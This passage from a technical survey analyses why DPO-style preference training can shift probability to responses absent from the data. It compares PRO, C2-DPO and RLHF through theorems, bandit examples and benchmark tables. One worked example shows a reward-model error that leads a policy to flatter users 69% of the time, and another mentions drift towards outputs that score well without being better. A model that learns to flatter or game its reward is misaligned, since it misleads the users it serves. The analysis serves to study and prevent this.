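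Asadi and colleagues tested four versions, combining either constraint with a squared or an absolute penalty. Starting from Zephyr-7B, all four beat DPO on 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge and results averaged over ten random seeds. The logarithmic versions did best. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades, they also scored higher than DPO and three other methods for preventing probability collapse. The advantage over DPO persisted with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, and with the older model GPT-J on summarising Reddit posts. These tests show that the penalty improves answers, but not that it keeps unseen responses near their reference probabilities. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand which unseen responses gain probability.

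### The regulariser inside the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the step from an ideal loss to a finite dataset. Their analysis rests on an identity that is easiest to follow for a single label. With u as the difference of implicit rewards, the DPO loss is

log(1 + e^(−u)) = −u/2 + log(e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)).

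The first term on the right keeps falling as the margin grows, so it pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one. The second term is symmetric about its minimum at u = 0, so it pulls the two implicit rewards together regardless of which response was preferred.

Guo and colleagues average over all pairs that the data-collecting distribution μ can produce. Apart from a constant, the DPO loss then splits into two parts:

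- **Optimiser:** −β · E[s(y) · log π(y)], where s(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from μ, minus one half.
- **Regulariser:** half the average, over pairs y₁ and y₂ drawn from μ, of the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)).

If μ gives every response a positive probability, the regulariser is zero only when all implicit rewards are equal. Normalisation then makes them all zero, so the policy equals the reference model. The complete regulariser therefore holds unseen responses in place.

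In practice, training replaces μ with the recorded responses, so the regulariser covers only the margins of recorded pairs. It stays at zero for any policy that multiplies the probabilities of y_w and y_l by the same factor, however small. Guo and colleagues call this "likelihood underdetermination". Because the regulariser doesn't use labels, they propose computing it over all responses, weighted by a coefficient α, while estimating the optimiser from the labelled data.

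Any optimum of this combined loss satisfies, for every response y,

α · E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) − ½] = [μ̂(y)/μ(y)] · ŝ(y),

where the average is over responses y′ drawn from μ, μ̂(y) is y's share of the recorded responses and ŝ(y) is its score in the recorded labels. For an unseen response μ̂(y) is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side rises steadily with r̂(y), so only one value of r̂(y) can make it zero, and this value is the same for every unseen response. All unseen responses therefore have the same ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which Guo and colleagues call C. Labelled responses with positive scores end above this baseline and those with negative scores end below it, while tied responses end exactly on it.

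The proof requires that μ give every response some probability and that an optimum exist. Developers choose μ, so they can meet the first condition. Ordinary DPO with one-sided labels fails the second because it has no optimum, but Guo and colleagues show that a large enough α guarantees one. For pairwise data and their choice of μ, α ≥ 1/η² is enough, where η is the share of μ's probability on labelled responses.

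At α = 1/η² the method is equivalent to DPO with extra labels that mark every comparison involving an unseen response as a tie. These ties link all the responses into one group, so no free direction remains. But no annotator made those judgements. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy under the true rewards multiplies C's reference probability by 2.7, solely because of C's quality. A common baseline treats C the same as any mediocre response that nobody compared. Restoring the regulariser makes the answer unique, but it adds no information about which unseen responses are good.

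### Treating all unseen responses as one

Computing the complete regulariser would require going through every possible string. Sampling extra responses from the model would cover only a few more of them, and Guo and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 to 100 times the resources of training. Their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), instead groups all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 − π(y_w) − π(y_l), which requires only numbers that DPO already uses.

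Suppose we give equal weight, in the four-response example, to the real comparison and to two invented ties, one between each labelled response and the hyper response. With β = 1, the optimum gives the preferred response 0.54, the rejected one 0.12 and the other two 0.34 together. Policies P and R, which had the same loss under DPO, now have losses of 1.93 and 5.45. The complete regulariser would split the 0.34 into 0.25 and 0.08, in line with the reference model, but the approximation has the same loss for any split.

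Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, the approximation gives each labelled response the same probability as the complete regulariser would, and gives the unseen responses the same total probability. They consider the loss of detail about individual unseen responses acceptable because a fixed total stops any one response's probability from rising indefinitely, and because most unseen responses start with a tiny probability. The first argument is weak for long responses. If the unseen responses already have nearly all the probability, one of them can take nearly all of it without changing the total.

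In their implementation, Guo and colleagues set the hyper response's implicit reward to exactly zero in all reported experiments, because the response's probability is so close to 1 that the reward and its gradient are already close to zero. The remaining penalty pulls each labelled response towards its own reference probability. For a single pair, the loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards are 0.76 for y_w and −0.76 for y_l. At β = 0.1, this makes y_w about 1,900 times as probable as under the reference model and reduces the probability of y_l by the same factor.

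### How PRO performed

The most direct evidence comes from implicit rewards during training. When Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred responses rose at first and then declined continuously, while under PRO they stayed positive throughout.

A second experiment used Pythia-6.9B and the Helpful and Harmless data, and treated longer responses as a sign that a model was drifting towards text that scores well without being better. At β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew sharply longer while its win rate, judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, fell. PRO's lengths and win rates stayed close to their first measurements. Length is an imperfect indicator of underdetermination, because average response length also grew, from 113.6 to 235.6, with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad and has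 no contrastive loss.

The next table gives the Mistral model's best results across several values of β. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat a fixed model's, as a percentage corrected here for length. MT-Bench is a score out of 10, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and ARC is a set of science questions. The binary version of PRO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

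| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| PRO, pairwise | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |
| PRO, binary | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 |

PRO's largest gain over DPO is about ten points on IFEval, while DPO keeps a small lead on ARC.

Guo and colleagues also discarded 99% of the good responses from the Helpful and Harmless data, so that training consisted almost entirely of lowering the probability of bad responses. At its default α of 2.5, the binary version of PRO collapsed, winning only 5.57% of comparisons and producing many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold didn't fix this, but raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% that the method reached with the full dataset. Guo and colleagues explain that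 β controls how soon the regulariser's gradient reaches its maximum strength, while α controls the maximum itself. Training needed a higher maximum because there were so many bad responses to push down.

### Two diagnoses and a similar restraint

Asadi and colleagues show that the DPO loss follows from an objective with no penalty on unseen responses. Guo and colleagues show that the same loss, averaged over a distribution that covers every response, contains an adequate regulariser. These findings are compatible because, under full coverage, a penalty on seen responses applies to every response. Asadi and colleagues' method, C2-DPO, adds a constraint to each recorded pair, while Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, in its ideal form extends the regulariser to all responses outside the pair.

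PRO's regulariser also differs from RLHF's penalty. The RLHF penalty averages over responses that the policy produces, so a response contributes nothing once its probability reaches zero. Dropping a response with a reference probability of 0.3 and rescaling the others gives a divergence of only 0.36. PRO's complete regulariser grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, so it keeps responses from disappearing. However, RLHF's penalty gives the most weight to whatever the policy produces most, even if that is an unseen response, whereas PRO's weights depend on μ, which may rarely produce that response.

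In practice, PRO and C2-DPO are similar. PRO's implicit rewards of 0.76 and −0.76 sum to zero, as C2-DPO's logarithmic constraint requires. Both methods tie the absolute probabilities of labelled responses to the reference model, which addresses the joint decline of y_w and y_l. Neither method, as its developers trained it, contains a term that depends on how the remaining probability is divided among unseen responses.

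## Does training a separate reward model avoid the problem?

In RLHF, unlike in DPO, every response has a fixed reward before policy training starts, so the KL penalty determines a single best policy. In the four-response example, the rewards of responses 3 and 4 would determine how much probability each one receives. But the preference data contain no information about those rewards, because the reward model's loss on a pair, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), involves only the two compared responses, just as DPO's does.

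Suppose the reward model scores the four responses −3.71, −4.71, 1.14 and −0.69. These are policy R's implicit rewards, and they fit the single comparison exactly as well as policy P's. Maximising the RLHF objective with these scores and β = 1 produces R, the policy that nearly always gives response 3. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a learned reward can remain underdetermined however large the dataset is. Training a separate reward model therefore moves the indeterminacy from the policy to the reward model. Any advantage must come from the scores that reward models give to unseen responses in practice, or from how the second stage uses those scores.

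### The claim that RLHF has fewer bad solutions

The standard algorithm for the second stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score well. According to Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), every policy that RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. The theorem assumes that PPO maximises the RLHF objective exactly.

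The subset relation follows from the correspondence between rewards and policies. Every policy has an implicit reward, and every reward function has an optimal policy. In both cases, the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of the corresponding reward. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same for both methods, and the optimal policy for any best-fitting reward model minimises the DPO loss.

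To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues use a bandit, a problem with a single choice and no later steps. There are three responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, which y₁ won against y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β).

This is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises it. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero. With a large enough reward gap between y₁ and y₂, RLHF ends close to (1, 0, 0).

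### The counterexample needs a reference probability of zero

Language models choose each token with a softmax, which gives every token some probability, so the probability of a whole string can be extremely small but in principle is never zero. If we change the reference model in the bandit to (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) still minimises the DPO loss, and RLHF can now get as close to it as we like. At β = 0.1, the reward model only has to score y₃ 0.84 higher than y₁ and score y₂ far below both. No comparison in the data conflicts with those scores.

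The same reasoning applies whenever the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can represent any reward function. If a DPO minimiser π also gives every response some probability, its implicit reward fits the comparisons as well as any reward function can, so reward-model training could return that reward. Since π is optimal for its own implicit reward, it is also an RLHF solution, and the two sets of solutions coincide. If one-sided labels mean that the loss only approaches its minimum, the argument applies to each policy along the way.

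*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same correspondence for annotators with differing preferences. If both methods use the same penalty strength, the DPO policy equals the RLHF policy for the maximum-likelihood reward. Rafailov and colleagues' proof about implicit rewards also requires a reference model that gives every response a nonzero probability, so the two methods differ on the bandit only when the conditions for replacing RLHF with DPO are not met.

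### A test with eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues also ran both methods on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the best response to each prompt was the one with the same number. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. The randomly generated preference data covered only some of the pairs for each prompt. DPO raised the probability of several responses that the data did not cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23.

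The reward model made similar mistakes, giving high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO still gave those responses a low probability and learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which can explain only part of it. At the RLHF optimum, a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model whenever its reward exceeds β · log Z(x). The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, so it can limit this increase but cannot push a response below its reference probability. If PPO did push an uncovered response that low, it was because other responses had higher rewards.

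The reward model's errors on uncovered responses were small enough for the correct response to win. That depends on the networks and the data, and nothing in the theorem suggests it would happen elsewhere. Still, the test shows that two procedures with the same set of solutions can reach different ones. PPO also beat DPO in Xu and colleagues' language-model experiments, although those comparisons involve many other differences.

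### What DPO needs the data to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object instead that the bandit relies on an infinite reward gap and allows implicit rewards to be arbitrarily wrong. Their own analysis is more favorable to DPO. It assumes that true rewards lie between −R and R, and that annotators compare responses sampled from the reference model. It also assumes that DPO's implicit reward, after adding back the constant β · log Z(x) for each prompt, differs from the true reward by a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference model's responses. Comparisons alone could not ensure this last condition, because they leave the constants undetermined.

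Even so, their Proposition 4.1 shows that DPO can fail completely. The proof again uses three responses, of which the reference model can produce only y₁ and y₂. Start with the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ by √ε each. The difference between them stays the same, so the policy still predicts every comparison correctly. But the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ both shrink by a factor of exp(−√ε/β), and the remainder goes to y₃:

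π(y₃) = 1 − exp(−√ε/β).

| Mean squared error ε | Reward error √ε | Probability of y₃ at β = 1 | Probability of y₃ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |

An error of 0.1 would be small for most reward models, but at β = 0.1 it moves 63% of the probability to a response that the reference model never produces. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. The factor exp(−√ε/β) is another example of the common factor that the DPO loss does not determine, and it could be even smaller without the accuracy assumption.

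The penalty is infinite only if the reference model gives y₃ a probability of zero, but the failure largely remains when the probability is tiny. If it is 10^−30, the policy still satisfies the accuracy assumption, because an error on y₃ has a weight of only 10^−30 in the average. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty for y₃ is then about 4.3. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, this is still more than twice the difference between the best and worst possible rewards.

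Song and colleagues give the corresponding result for IPO in Proposition 4.2, assuming that the policy exactly minimises the IPO loss averaged over everything the data-collecting distribution can produce. This loss again leaves the total probability of y₁ and y₂ undetermined, so some minimisers give probability to y₃ and have an infinite divergence.

To rule out such failures, Song and colleagues assume global coverage, which means there is a number C_glo such that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every response and every possible policy. Under this condition, their Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant times C_glo · √ε.

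Any softmax model formally satisfies global coverage, but this guarantee is vacuous for a language model because no realistic ε would make C_glo · √ε small. A policy can put all its probability on the response with the lowest reference probability, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that probability. With K possible responses, the lowest probability is at most 1/K, so C_glo is at least K, which is about 10^470 for strings of 100 tokens.

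### What a limit on rewards achieves

For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The policy then cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference model. Its KL divergence equals its average reward divided by β, minus log Z(x). By Jensen's inequality, log Z(x) is at least the reference model's average reward divided by β. Two averages of numbers between −R′ and R′ differ by at most 2R′, so

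KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. RLHF therefore needs only local coverage, which means the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) has to stay below some constant C for policies within this divergence limit, not for all policies. By Theorem 4.2, RLHF falls short of the best objective by at most a constant times C · √ε, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error. Because policies near the reference model are a subset of all policies, C is never larger than C_glo.

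Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit. The theorems thus compare a bounded reward model with an unbounded implicit reward. Their appendix supports this reading by showing that DPO obtains the same kind of guarantee under local coverage, without any reward model, if we discard every policy whose divergence exceeds 2R′/β.

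Limiting the reward gives stronger protection than local coverage alone suggests. The optimal policy for a limited reward can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(2R′/β), or about 485 million at these settings, so a string with a reference probability of 10^−30 stays below 10^−21. A divergence of 20 would by itself allow a policy to put about 30% of its probability on that string, so C is at least 3 × 10^29.

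Song and colleagues describe a response with a reference probability of 1/n⁴ whose reward is too high by n, which gives a mean squared error of only 1/n². With n = 10, the reference model produces the response once in 10,000 samples and its reward is 10 points too high, but the mean squared error is only 0.01. They use the example against DPO, but a separate reward model could make the same mistake and lead RLHF to the same policy.

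Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 reduces the error, but the error can still be harmful. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses flatters the user, and that the preference data contains no such responses. The reward model scores these answers 1 and all others 0. At β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the policy produces one 69% of the time. The divergence is 5.7, well below the limit of 20. If the true reward of these answers is −1 and the other scores are right, the reward model's mean squared error is 0.0004, so testing it on ordinary samples from the reference model would probably not reveal the problem.

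### When the two methods agree

Three of the researchers behind the coverage results later co-wrote *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optima regardless of coverage or the number of comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log-probabilities. The proof also assumes exact optimisation and, for the version with a reference model, that the policy network can represent the relevant optimal policies.

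The two results are compatible. Song and colleagues limit the explicit reward but not the implicit one, so the two methods choose from different sets of reward functions. Swamy and colleagues remove that difference, and the separation between the methods disappears. Their proof assumes for simplicity that each loss has one minimiser, and they note that without that assumption the argument applies to sets of minimisers. Only the version for sets is relevant when responses are missing from the data, and it does not imply that two training runs will choose the same minimiser.

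Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They argue that the methods pursue equivalent objectives only if

log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

for every pair in the data. This inequality means that the best policy under the RLHF objective makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose that the reward gap is 1, β is 1 and the reference model produces y_l 20 times as often as y_w. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of y_w by 2.72, so it still produces y_l about seven times as often.

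Both methods have this weakness. The step in DPO's derivation that replaces a reward difference with a difference of log-ratios is valid whichever response is more probable. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is therefore lowest at the same odds of seven to one. Yang and colleagues point out that RLHF also ends up preferring y_l in such cases. Their condition covers only when the shared optimum ranks a compared pair correctly, so it places no restriction on unseen responses.

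Real networks may also be unable to represent the true reward or the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse this case assuming unlimited comparisons sampled from the reference model, so no response that model can produce is missing. They evaluate each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
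|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the bottom right case, the methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. Shi and colleagues conclude from the four cases that, in general, each method produces the best policy for its own reward, explicit or implicit, so any difference in performance comes from a difference in the quality of those rewards.

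### Whether sampling helps by itself

Many experiments have found that RLHF and other methods that sample from the policy during training outperform DPO. Swamy and colleagues tried to isolate the cause with Pythia language models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on these pairs. With GPT-4o as judge, this "online" DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO. In a follow-up with different amounts of preference data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points.

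A limit on rewards cannot explain this gap, because the procedure uses the reward model only to rank summaries. A stronger KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation, since both versions used the same DPO loss and hyperparameters. Swamy and colleagues cite further evidence that the penalty is not the full explanation. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues that adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO, improves results without closing the gap to RLHF, and some methods with no reference model perform well.

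Sampling changes which responses appear in the training pairs. Most of the 25 summaries do not appear in the original data, and two of them now receive a label. But that label comes from the reward model, which learned from the same human comparisons as DPO. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling from the policy therefore adds no new information about what people prefer. In principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. In their experiments, adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate.

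So in practice, a reward model influences responses outside the preference data through sampling. Sampling determines which of those responses are scored, and the quality of the result depends on whether the scores are right.

### Why a reward model may generalise better

Swamy and colleagues tested those scores directly by comparing three ways of using the same network to score summaries: a separate reward model that scores the whole text, a policy's summed log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. The separate reward model predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. They also used each method to pick the best of N new summaries, sampled either from the model before preference training or from a DPO policy. As N grew, the quality of the chosen summaries came to follow the same order.

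This is the most relevant evidence about missing responses, because nearly all the new summaries would have been absent from the preference data. The separate reward model was trained with no more information about them than DPO was, but its predictions about them were more accurate.

One possible reason is that judging a finished text is easier than writing one. Shi and colleagues formalize this for two-token answers. A reward model scores the complete answer, but a policy chooses the first token before the second exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. In their example, the network represents the first token with d features, only k of which affect the reward. After n comparisons, the error of a reward model trained to rely on only a few features is at most proportional to k · log(d)/n, ignoring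 smaller terms. DPO's error is proportional to d/n, because the effect of continuations spreads across all the features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k · log(d) is about 69, while d is 1,000.

The example is artificial, and the advantage depends on a training method that exploits the small number of relevant features. But Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), which they trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. An explicit reward model needed less data than DPO's implicit reward to predict preferences well.

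If this explanation is correct, a reward model should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, they limited summaries to two words, and online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. But the gain could also have been small because the data left out a smaller share of the possible responses. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so each comparison covers more of what the policy might write.

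The result on their other task is harder to explain through coverage. They kept summaries at full length but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To predict this score, a reward model would in effect have to work out the human summary, and a model that could do that could also write it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, even though the number of possible responses was as large as before. This favours the view that reward models help on ordinary summaries because people's preferences about them are relatively simple to learn.

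RLHF can do worse than DPO when its reward model generalises badly. Shi and colleagues found this when they froze most of a reward model's layers, so that it could not learn the preferences properly, but trained all of the policy's layers.

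## Does gradient descent move probability to unseen responses?

Many policies minimise a DPO-style loss, including some that almost never produce a preferred response, but a training run approaches only one of them. It starts at the reference model and takes small steps that lower the loss. The policy it approaches depends on how the model computes its probabilities. If every response has its own parameter, DPO on a single pair ends close to the preferred response, and unseen responses gain probability only temporarily, if at all. In a language model, responses share parameters, and unseen responses can gain far more.

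### When each response has its own parameter

Suppose response k has its own adjustable number z_k, called a logit, and the policy is the softmax

π_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The log-probability of a response is its logit minus log Σ_j exp(z_j). This second term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels:

log π_w − log π_l = z_w − z_l.

The loss on a pair therefore depends on only two logits. With learning rate η and implicit-reward margin u, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss has three effects:

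- z_w rises by ηβ · σ(−u).
- z_l falls by the same amount.
- No other logit moves.

IPO and SLiC change the size of the step, but the two movements remain equal and opposite.

Unseen responses can still gain or lose probability because the sum in the denominator changes. This multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same as in the reference model. After a single pair, the loss leaves K − 2 directions free, but the starting point and the symmetric updates together determine the model's position along all of them.

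Two cases illustrate the possible effects of renormalisation. In both, training has multiplied the preferred response's weight, exp(z_w), by 4 and divided the rejected response's weight by 4.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Case 1, after | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Case 2, before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Case 2, after | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

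In case 1 the weights become 0.20, 0.15 and 0.35, which sum to 0.70, so dividing by the sum raises the unseen response from 0.35 to 0.50. The sum is below 1 because the rejected response's weight fell by 0.45, while quadrupling the preferred response's 0.05 added only 0.15. In case 2 the weights sum to 1.75, so dividing by the sum lowers the unseen response to 0.19.

If training multiplies the preferred response's weight by t and divides the rejected response's weight by t, unseen responses end up more probable than they started only if the rejected response was initially more than t times as probable as the preferred one. In case 1, that ratio is 12. The unseen response's probability peaks at about 0.50 when t is 3.5, where the preferred and rejected responses are equally likely. It returns to its starting value of 0.35 when t reaches 12 and falls to 0.07 when t reaches 100. At β = 0.1,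 the DPO loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.48 by t = 12, so increasing t further still lowers it. IPO can stop earlier. At β = 1, it reaches its target when t is 1.65, which leaves the unseen response at 0.44.

### From a uniform start, unseen responses can only lose

The second case is an instance of a general rule. Suppose annotators have compared m responses in any number of pairs, and that all m were equally probable at the start. Let δ_k be the total change in the logit of compared response k. Every update adds to one logit exactly what it subtracts from another, so the changes sum to zero. Jensen's inequality states that the average of some exponentials is at least the exponential of their average:

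(1/m) · Σ exp(δ_k) ≥ exp((1/m) · Σ δ_k) = exp(0) = 1.

The total weight of the compared responses therefore never drops below its starting value. The weight of the unseen responses doesn't change, so their share of the probability can only fall or stay the same. This result holds for DPO, IPO and SLiC, for any number of steps and even for random labels. It requires plain gradient descent, in which all logits share one learning rate. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately, can make the two movements unequal.

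### A bandit with the opposite result

An experiment by Song and colleagues seems to contradict this rule. They set up a bandit with 500 responses, drew each response's reward at random between −10 and 10, and sampled 10,000 pairs from the first 250 responses. They labelled the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, then trained a policy with DPO for 5,000 iterations. The average probability of the 250 responses outside the data rose.

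They assumed that learning about one response gave no information about another. With a separate logit for each response and a uniform start, the average should have fallen sharply. If training at β = 1 had recovered the true reward gaps, the unseen half's share of the probability would have dropped from 50% to about 0.1%.

Song and colleagues do not give the policy formula or the optimiser when they describe the bandit. They refer back to an experiment with 100 responses, where they say they used stochastic gradient descent for DPO and mention a uniform reference model when describing the reinforcement-learning method. They call the policy in that experiment a softmax, but the printed formula has no exponential and simply divides each response's score by the sum of the scores.

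Taking that formula literally would reverse the result. If π_k = w_k / Σ_j w_j, a gradient step adds ηβ · σ(−u)/w_w to the winner's score and subtracts ηβ · σ(−u)/w_l from the loser's. Once the winner's score is higher, it rises by less than the loser's falls. For small steps, the sum of the squared scores of the compared responses stays constant, and for a given sum of squares, the sum of the scores is largest when they are all equal. From a uniform start, the compared responses' total probability can therefore only fall, and the unseen half's share could rise from 50% to as much as 94%.

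This would explain the reported rise, but the missing exponential may only be a misprint. Song and colleagues don't say why the probability rose, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. The experiment is weak evidence that DPO favours unseen responses when nothing links them to the responses being compared.

### What changes when responses consist of tokens

A language model has no separate logit for each response. It computes logits for the next token, given the text so far. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the exact gradient of the DPO loss for these token logits. At each position in the preferred response, a gradient step changes the logit of token v by

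ηβ · σ(−u) · (1[v is the actual next token] − π(v | text so far)),

where the bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At each position in the rejected response, the change has the opposite sign.

As long as the two responses share the same opening words, the terms containing π cancel, as they did for whole responses. After the first difference, the contexts differ, so the terms remain. Within the rejected response, gradient descent then raises the logit of every alternative to the actual next token, in proportion to that alternative's current probability.

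Gradient descent changes the probabilities of unseen responses even if every context has its own independent logits. Suppose responses consist of two tokens, each either A or B, and all four responses start with a probability of 25%. Annotators prefer AA to BA. In the first small step, the log-probabilities of AA, AB, BB and BA change in the proportions +3, +1, −1 and −3. Annotators never compared AB or BB, but AB gains probability because it shares its first token with the preferred response, and BB loses probability because it shares its first token with the rejected one.

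Real networks also link responses through shared weights, which compute the logits in every context. This link can make an uncovered response more probable even when each response is a single output, as happened in Xu and colleagues' test with eight prompts.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse these links by asking how one update on a training example changes the model's predictions elsewhere. To first order, the change in log-probabilities is

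−η · A · K · G.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change made for one text carries over to another. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. DPO has one product of these three terms for y_w and another, with the opposite sign, for y_l. A paraphrase of y_w has a large K with y_w, so training raises its probability too, while the probability of a string of random words hardly changes.

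The downward push on y_l has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. The next table shows it for four tokens with independent logits. The middle column shows the result of one large gradient step that only lowers the log-probability of D, and the last column shows the result of adding an equal step that raises the log-probability of B.

| Token | Start | Push D down | Push D down and B up |
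|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Pushing D down frees only 0.04 of probability, yet A gains 0.11 because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland prove that such a push always raises the probability of the most likely token among the others. They also find that less likely tokens tend to lose probability, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked or the rejected token was already improbable.

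The last prediction is the reverse of what happens with one logit per response, where lowering an improbable rejected response frees almost no probability for other responses. The final column of the table shows why: when the upward and downward pushes act on the same distribution, their side effects cancel and A loses probability. Squeezing therefore occurs only if the pushes act in different contexts or carry over to other texts by different amounts.

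Ren and Sutherland tested this in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the preferred response (y_w), the rejected response (y_l), and several kinds of unseen text, including paraphrases of both responses. Every kind of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. The log-probability of paraphrases of y_w fell faster than that of y_w itself, but more slowly than that of paraphrases of y_l.

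They then looked at the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred response, y_w. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, which is good evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked. But it doesn't identify a response that gained probability. Each token was predicted from the preceding words of y_w rather than from the model's own earlier choices, so the tokens together might not form a text that the model would write.

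Ren and Sutherland also tested a remedy that follows from their explanation. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer push down improbable text. The most probable tokens then gained probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. Before DPO, the ordinary model had done slightly better with both judges.

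Later studies report related patterns. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same decomposition to vision-language models and traces squeezing to rejected responses that are already easy for the model to rule out. The DPO loss on these pairs is small, but training can still push the rejected responses down too strongly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds, using Pythia-410M and the Helpful and Harmless data, that probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about, while low-probability regions lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

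### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study likelihood displacement, their term for the preferred response becoming less likely while the loss falls. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Squeezing is a proposed mechanism for displacement, which may also have other causes, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same phenomenon.

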